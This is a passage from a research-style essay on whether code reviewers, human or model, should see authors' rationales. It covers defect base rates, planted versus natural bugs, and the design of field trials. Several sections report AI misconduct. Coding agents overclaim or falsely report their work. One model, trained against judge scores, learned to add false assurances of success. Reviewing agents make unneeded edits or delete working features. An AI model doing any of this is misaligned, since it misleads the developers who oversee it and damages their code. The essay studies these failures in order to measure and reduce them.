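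The experimenter should set the margin in advance, based on how much harm a missed defect would do. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but acknowledges not setting it before the measurements. For a team whose reviewer sees 1,000 defective changes a year, a 5-point margin means accepting up to 50 additional misses. A team that reviews security code might need a margin of 1 or 2 points, and far more seeded defects to test it.

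Establishing equivalence within a margin takes about as much data as detecting an effect of that size. With 13% discordant pairs, a margin of 5 points and no true effect, an experimenter needs about 450 defects for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. If only a fall in detection matters, about 320 defects are enough, because the experimenter has to rule out a change in just one direction.

The experiment should also include a check that it could have found an effect. Kaplan trained models on harmful medical advice to confirm that the questions could detect the change. A review experiment could add an arm that tells reviewers what the defect is, as Guo and colleagues did by naming the missing piece of code. If detection doesn't rise in that arm, reviewers may be ignoring the text, or the defects may be so easy that reviewers already find nearly all of them.

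## How far the results carry over to everyday review

In these experiments, researchers chose the defects and usually wrote the explanations that reviewers saw. In everyday review, defects are rarer, changes are larger and most authors are honest. Each of these differences can change the size of the effect or how much it matters to a team deciding whether its reviewers should see the author's description.

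### Defects are rare

The invented reviewer in the first section detects 80% of defects and flags 30% of clean changes. There, 73% of its flags were right because half the items were defective. If only 20 of 1,000 changes are defective, it flags 16 of them along with 294 clean changes, so about 5% of its flags are right.

A defect share of a few percent is realistic for code that a project has already accepted. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests in popular open-source projects and looked for later pull requests that repaired them. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agent-written changes and 2.34% of the human-written ones had been repaired. The count leaves out defects that nobody found within a month and those that reviewers had already stopped, so the share among changes awaiting review is probably higher. The gap between agents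 and people is less certain, since *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them and found mostly no significant difference.

The next table applies the first section's two possible effects of a rationale to 1,000 changes with 20 defects. All the rates are invented.

| Reviewer | Detection | False alarms | Defects found | Clean changes flagged | Flags that are right |
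|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 80% | 30% | 16 | 294 | 5% |
| Rationale lowers detection only | 60% | 30% | 12 | 294 | 4% |
| Rationale lowers both rates | 60% | 10% | 12 | 98 | 11% |

In the balanced experiment, a rationale that lowered both rates led to 20 fewer detections and 20 fewer false alarms. In the everyday case, it leads to 4 fewer detections and 196 fewer false alarms, so a team would have much more reason to accept the trade than the balanced experiment suggests.

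The rates themselves may also depend on how common defects are. A developer who has found nothing wrong in the last forty changes may read the next one less carefully and rely more on its description. The people in the experiments each reviewed too few pieces of work to show such a habit. A model that reads each change in a fresh context can't learn from experience how common defects are, so it wouldn't form one.

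### Planted defects and natural ones

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted and unplanted bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. Twelve model reviewers judged whether modules written in the design language Verilog met their specifications. Each design had a correct module, a copy with one operator changed on purpose, and a faulty module that a code-generating model had produced while trying to meet the specification. The reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%) and 28 of 504 unplanted ones (5.6%). They rejected the correct modules about equally often in the two comparisons (21% and 22%).

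The effect went in the same direction for ten of the twelve reviewers, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The test treats the 504 verdicts in each group as independent, although they come from only 42 designs. The unplanted bugs are a model's failures on benchmark tasks, which may differ from engineers' mistakes.

When an experiment uses bugs that nobody planted, someone has to confirm that they are bugs. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "buggy" modules worked exactly like the correct ones and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, those six accounted for half of the missed bugs. In an experiment on rationales, a module like these would make a truthful assurance look misleading.

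Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a far larger gap. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.847 on 100 planted bugs and 0.066 on 50 real pull requests. But the effects of size and realism can't be separated, because none of the planted changes exceeded 40 lines and all but two of the real ones had at least 50. The labels on the real changes are also doubtful. These pull requests repaired bugs, and a program marked the lines they removed or changed as the defects, so a reviewer who correctly found nothing wrong with a repair scored a miss. On a separate benchmark of 50 real pull requests, where people had selected the expected comments, the same model scored 0.364, which is well above 0.066 but still much lower than its score on planted bugs.

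How an experimenter plants a bug affects how natural it looks. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), a model told to insert a bug tends to make a small local edit that has little connection to how defects arise. A model told to rewrite a piece of code sometimes gets it wrong by accident, which is closer to how people introduce bugs. Experimenters can also rate their bugs for realism. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), a set of planted machine-learning bugs, the lowest of five ratings is for overt sabotage justified by invented comments, and the highest ratings are for bugs that resemble honest mistakes.

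Natural defects also differ from planted ones because they can come from the same mistaken belief as the author's explanation. Suppose the author of `read_sample` leaves out the check for negative indexes because they believe that no other part of the program ever passes one. The description might then say "callers only pass valid indexes", and a reviewer would have to read the calling code to discover the mistake. None of the code experiments described here varies an explanation of this kind, so they may understate how persuasive an honest but mistaken author can be.

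### Larger changes and missing context

In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that models missed most of the defects in a set of real pull requests. They started from documented bugs in well-known Python projects and used the version history to find the pull request that introduced the lines each repair removed. They discarded bugs that came from several pull requests and bugs that a model judged no reviewer could have caught. They also checked a set of 174 by hand. On that set, GPT-5.2 found 27% of the defects in a single pass and GPT-5-mini found 18%. When prompted to go back and search for missed bugs, they found 33% and 28%.

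These rates are low partly because the projects had merged every pull request in the set, so each defect had already got past whatever review the project gave it. The defects that reviewers catch before a merge are probably easier to find on average.

An anchoring effect of a given number of percentage points is proportionally larger when reviewers find few defects to begin with. If a reviewer finds 27% of the defects without a rationale, a misleading rationale can't lower detection by more than 27 points, and an 11-point loss would remove about two-fifths of the defects the reviewer would otherwise find. The experiments on short functions can't show whether the loss stays constant in points, in proportion, or in neither when the starting rate is lower.

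The models in Pereira and colleagues' experiment read the original description with every diff, so the published rates already include its influence. Running the same 174 reviews without the descriptions would measure the effect of real rationales on real defects. It would not measure false alarms, because every diff contains a defect. Comments that miss the known bug can't all be counted as false alarms either. Only 3% to 5% of the models' comments identified that bug, but a model judge considered between 48% and 84% of all comments useful.

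Some defects are not visible in the diff. Pereira and colleagues found that reviewers were less likely to detect defects that affected usability or whether the software does what it should, and suggest that catching these requires knowledge of the wider system. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a reviewing agent that looks up callers, shared data and project conventions. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent reached an F1 score of 25.1% against expert-verified comments on 200 real pull requests, compared with 11.6% for the same model in Claude Code, a general coding agent.

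A reviewer who can't see the calling code may have only the author's word for what it does. That reviewer can learn things from a true description that they couldn't learn elsewhere, but can't refute a false one. Both the benefit and the harm of rationales could therefore be larger in everyday review than in the experiments. Access to the whole repository reduces the problem, although Brown and colleagues' judges sometimes deferred to a note even after checking the facts themselves.

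The order in which reviewers work may also matter. Shahriar and colleagues required the reviewer's verdict before its explanation, while a developer usually reads and comments before approving. Mahmud tested the order on three models and found that putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. A combined change to the prompt had already helped these three, mostly by reducing false alarms, so the gain is probably smaller for other models. Verdict-first experiments may still overstate the false-alarm rate in everyday review.

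### How often real descriptions are false

Agents' descriptions usually match the code on measures that researchers can apply to thousands of pull requests. Gong and colleagues found that 1.7% of descriptions were clearly inconsistent with the code, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports that agents' descriptions are close in meaning to their diffs. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that agents are better than people at describing single commits (the steps that make up a pull request) but worse at summarising whole pull requests.

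Similarity measures of this kind can't detect most misleading rationales. A description that says a function checks both ends of an array is nearly identical in topic and vocabulary to one that says it checks only the upper end. Finding the false one requires comparing each claim with the evidence.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked reports that agents gave developers in chat against the agents' own records of their commands and the results. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also tested an automatic detector on most of these reports, and its published error rates imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful. An agent may write more carefully in a pull request than in chat.

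In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the result to a branch that the pull request did not track. Claims like this are based on real work, unlike the invented checks in Liu and Gao's notes. Many of these claims are closer to overclaiming, the condition that the experiments have tested least.

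Claims about speed are especially unreliable. *Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,343 agent-written pull requests meant to improve performance, and 57% offered only reasoning or no evidence. The researchers rebuilt and timed 82 of them. The code ran faster in 32, showed no clear change in 28, and ran slower in 22. The sample is small, and a model wrote the test programs without knowing the claims, so some tests may have missed the conditions in which a change helps. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 18 of 30 merged fixes delivered what they claimed, 3 fell short, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Only 6 of 23 rejected fixes held up.

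Agents' descriptions seem fairly reliable about what the author changed but much less reliable about what the change achieves, so reviewers mainly need protection from claims about its effects.

### When showing the rationale pays

A team can weigh the help it gets from accurate rationales against the harm from misleading ones. Suppose that an accurate rationale raises detection by g points compared with no rationale, and that a misleading one lowers it by l points. If a share m of the defective changes come with a misleading rationale and the rest with an accurate one, showing the rationales changes detection by

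(1 − m) × g − m × l

This is positive when m is below g / (g + l). The values in the next table are invented.

| Gain from an accurate rationale (g) | Loss from a misleading one (l) | Break-even share | Net change if 10% are misleading | Net change if 40% are misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 10 points | 29% | +2.6 | −1.6 |
| 1 point | 10 points | 9% | −0.1 | −3.4 |
| 4 points | 2 points | 67% | +3.4 | +1.6 |

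The rule depends on the share of misleading rationales among defective changes, which can be far higher than the share among all changes. In the `read_sample` example, the defect turns an ordinary sentence about bounds checking into a misleading one. If 2% of changes are defective and 1% of all descriptions are misleading, half the defective changes could have a misleading description. So a team can't conclude from a figure like Gong and colleagues' 1.7% that it is safely below the break-even point.

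Estimates of g and l are also rough. Liu and Gao's results for deepseek-chat suggest a g of about 6 points and an l of about 5, which gives a break-even share of about 55%. But the true notes used to estimate g often named the missing check. If ordinary accurate descriptions add only 1 point, the break-even share falls to 17%. The formula would also need a third term to cover rationales that overclaim, and none of the experiments gives a reliable value for that term.

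The rule also leaves out false alarms, which matter a lot when defects are rare. If 20 of 1,000 changes have defects, lowering the detection rate by one percentage point means 0.2 more missed defects, while lowering the false alarm rate by one point means 9.8 fewer false alarms. A rationale that lowers both rates by one point is worth showing if a missed defect does less harm than 49 needless investigations, which may be the case for a prototype but not for a payment system.

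Descriptions are useful for more than helping reviewers find defects. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026), a study of 80,000 pull requests, reports that developers value statements of purpose and explanations of code because they preserve a project's history. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists missing descriptions as a cause of clarifying questions and delays. A team that finds rationales harmful to review can keep them in the record and withhold them only from the reviewer. It could also show the reviewer the purpose of a change but withhold claims that the change is correct or tested.

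### Authors and reviewers adapt

Experimenters keep an explanation's wording fixed, but authors can change theirs in response to reviewers. In tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, descriptions tailored to a particular reviewer hid vulnerabilities far better than fixed ones. Experiments with fixed wordings may therefore greatly underestimate how much a deceptive author's explanation can reduce detection. Removing the description restored detection in every case that the tailored descriptions had affected, so withholding descriptions may be worthwhile, despite the drawbacks, where a project accepts changes from strangers.

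Explanations can adapt to win approval without anyone intending to mislead reviewers. Yang and colleagues describe a model, trained to simulate an agent's working environment, that learned to add assurances of success to its outputs. Its scores from a judge rose, but its accuracy didn't. A company that trains a coding agent on reviewers' approvals could teach it to write reassuring descriptions in the same way, which would increase the share of misleading rationales.

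Reviewers also learn which authors to trust. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that projects accepted between 31% and 37% of performance fixes from agents with little or no record in the repository, and 70% from those with the strongest record. The agents with stronger records may have written better fixes. But a reviewer who knows the author also has a reason to give the same explanation more or less weight, and in most of the experiments the reviewer has no history with the author.

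### What happens after the verdict

A detection rate counts every defect equally. Pereira and colleagues' models found more of the high-severity defects than the low-severity ones, which suggests that detection rates on mixed sets understate how well reviewers catch serious faults. This result doesn't show whether a misleading rationale makes reviewers miss mostly serious defects or mostly minor ones. A 10-point drop in detection might matter little for minor faults but could be disastrous for security holes. If the answer key rates the severity of each defect, experimenters can report the drop separately for each level.

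False alarms matter too, especially when an agent acts on them. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) told three models to review and fix five correct pull requests, with 25 runs per model. Working alone, Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs, Fable 5.1 in 80% and Sonnet 5.5 in 100%. Fable deleted the feature in its other five runs. When the models worked with an external checker, which found nothing to report, they left the code alone in all 75 runs.

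Imbue, a company that works on coding agents, describes a small test in *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026). A reviewing tool raised issues on 8 of 15 tasks that another agent had solved correctly. Six of the eight were requests for more tests. A third agent then made the fixes, and in one task it broke working code by changing more than the review had asked for.

The reviewer's explanation can also do harm when the fixing agent reads it. In another of Imbue's tests, Claude Sonnet changed 46 lines on average when it received the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when it received a summary. On one task, it passed 16 of 17 tests after reading the summary and 8 of 17 after reading the full version. Telling the agent to fix only what it was confident about prevented the worst failures. An author's rationale could prevent some of this damage by making the reviewer raise fewer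 false alarms, but a comparison of detection rates would not measure that benefit.

People also spend time dealing with false claims. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, where a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted the error, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took very long. These figures leave out misleading claims that nobody challenged, which may take up more time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that when agent-written changes needed repair, the agent that wrote the change opened 70% of the verified repairs and people opened 27%.

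### Experiments in live review

A field experiment can avoid most of these differences by measuring reviews that would have happened anyway. Researchers could seed defects into a team's ordinary changes and vary their descriptions. The reviewers have to agree to this beforehand. In the "hypocrite commits" incident, which Alexopoulos and colleagues cite, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately vulnerable patches to Linux kernel reviewers who had not agreed to take part, and some got past them.

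The reviewers consent to the trial and know that some changes over the coming months will contain planted defects, but not which ones. A coordinator who does no reviewing makes these seeded changes by planting defects in real ones, and assigns each a rationale at random. The merge system blocks every seeded change, even if a reviewer approves it, and the coordinator reveals the defect as soon as the review is over. The coordinator ends the trial if a seeded change gets past the block, or if the extra work delays urgent repairs beyond a preset limit. Reviewers who know about the trial may be more careful than usual, but this applies to every arm.

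The main difficulty is the number of changes the trial needs. Measuring a drop in the detection rate from 75% to 60% takes about 150 seeded defects in each of two arms. If the coordinator seeds a defect in only one change in 50, to keep defects rare, the trial needs 15,000 changes. Seeding more often makes the trial shorter but less like everyday review.

In the other design, the experimenter plants no defects and hides the description for a random half of incoming changes until the reviewer has given a verdict. A reviewer who needs the description sooner can ask for it, but the analysis still counts that change in its assigned group. Otherwise the hardest changes would drop out of the hidden-description group and distort the comparison. The experimenter compares the problems reviewers raise, the time they take, and how often a merged change needs repair within 30 days.

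Repairs are a slow measure because they are rare. Detecting an increase in the repair rate from 4% to 5% would take about 6,700 merged changes in each arm. Repairs also reveal only the defects that someone later notices, but this affects both arms equally if the full description is back in the record after the verdict.

Withholding the description is easier when the reviewer is a model, because two fresh copies can review every change, one with the description and one without. The team sees only one copy's comments, and people who don't know which copy wrote each comment sort all of them into real defects and mistakes. Keeping the description from the second copy takes some care. Sehgal and colleagues hid the title, description and commit messages from the model that wrote their test programs, moved the version history out of its reach, and then searched the model's records for any attempt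 to open the pull request online.
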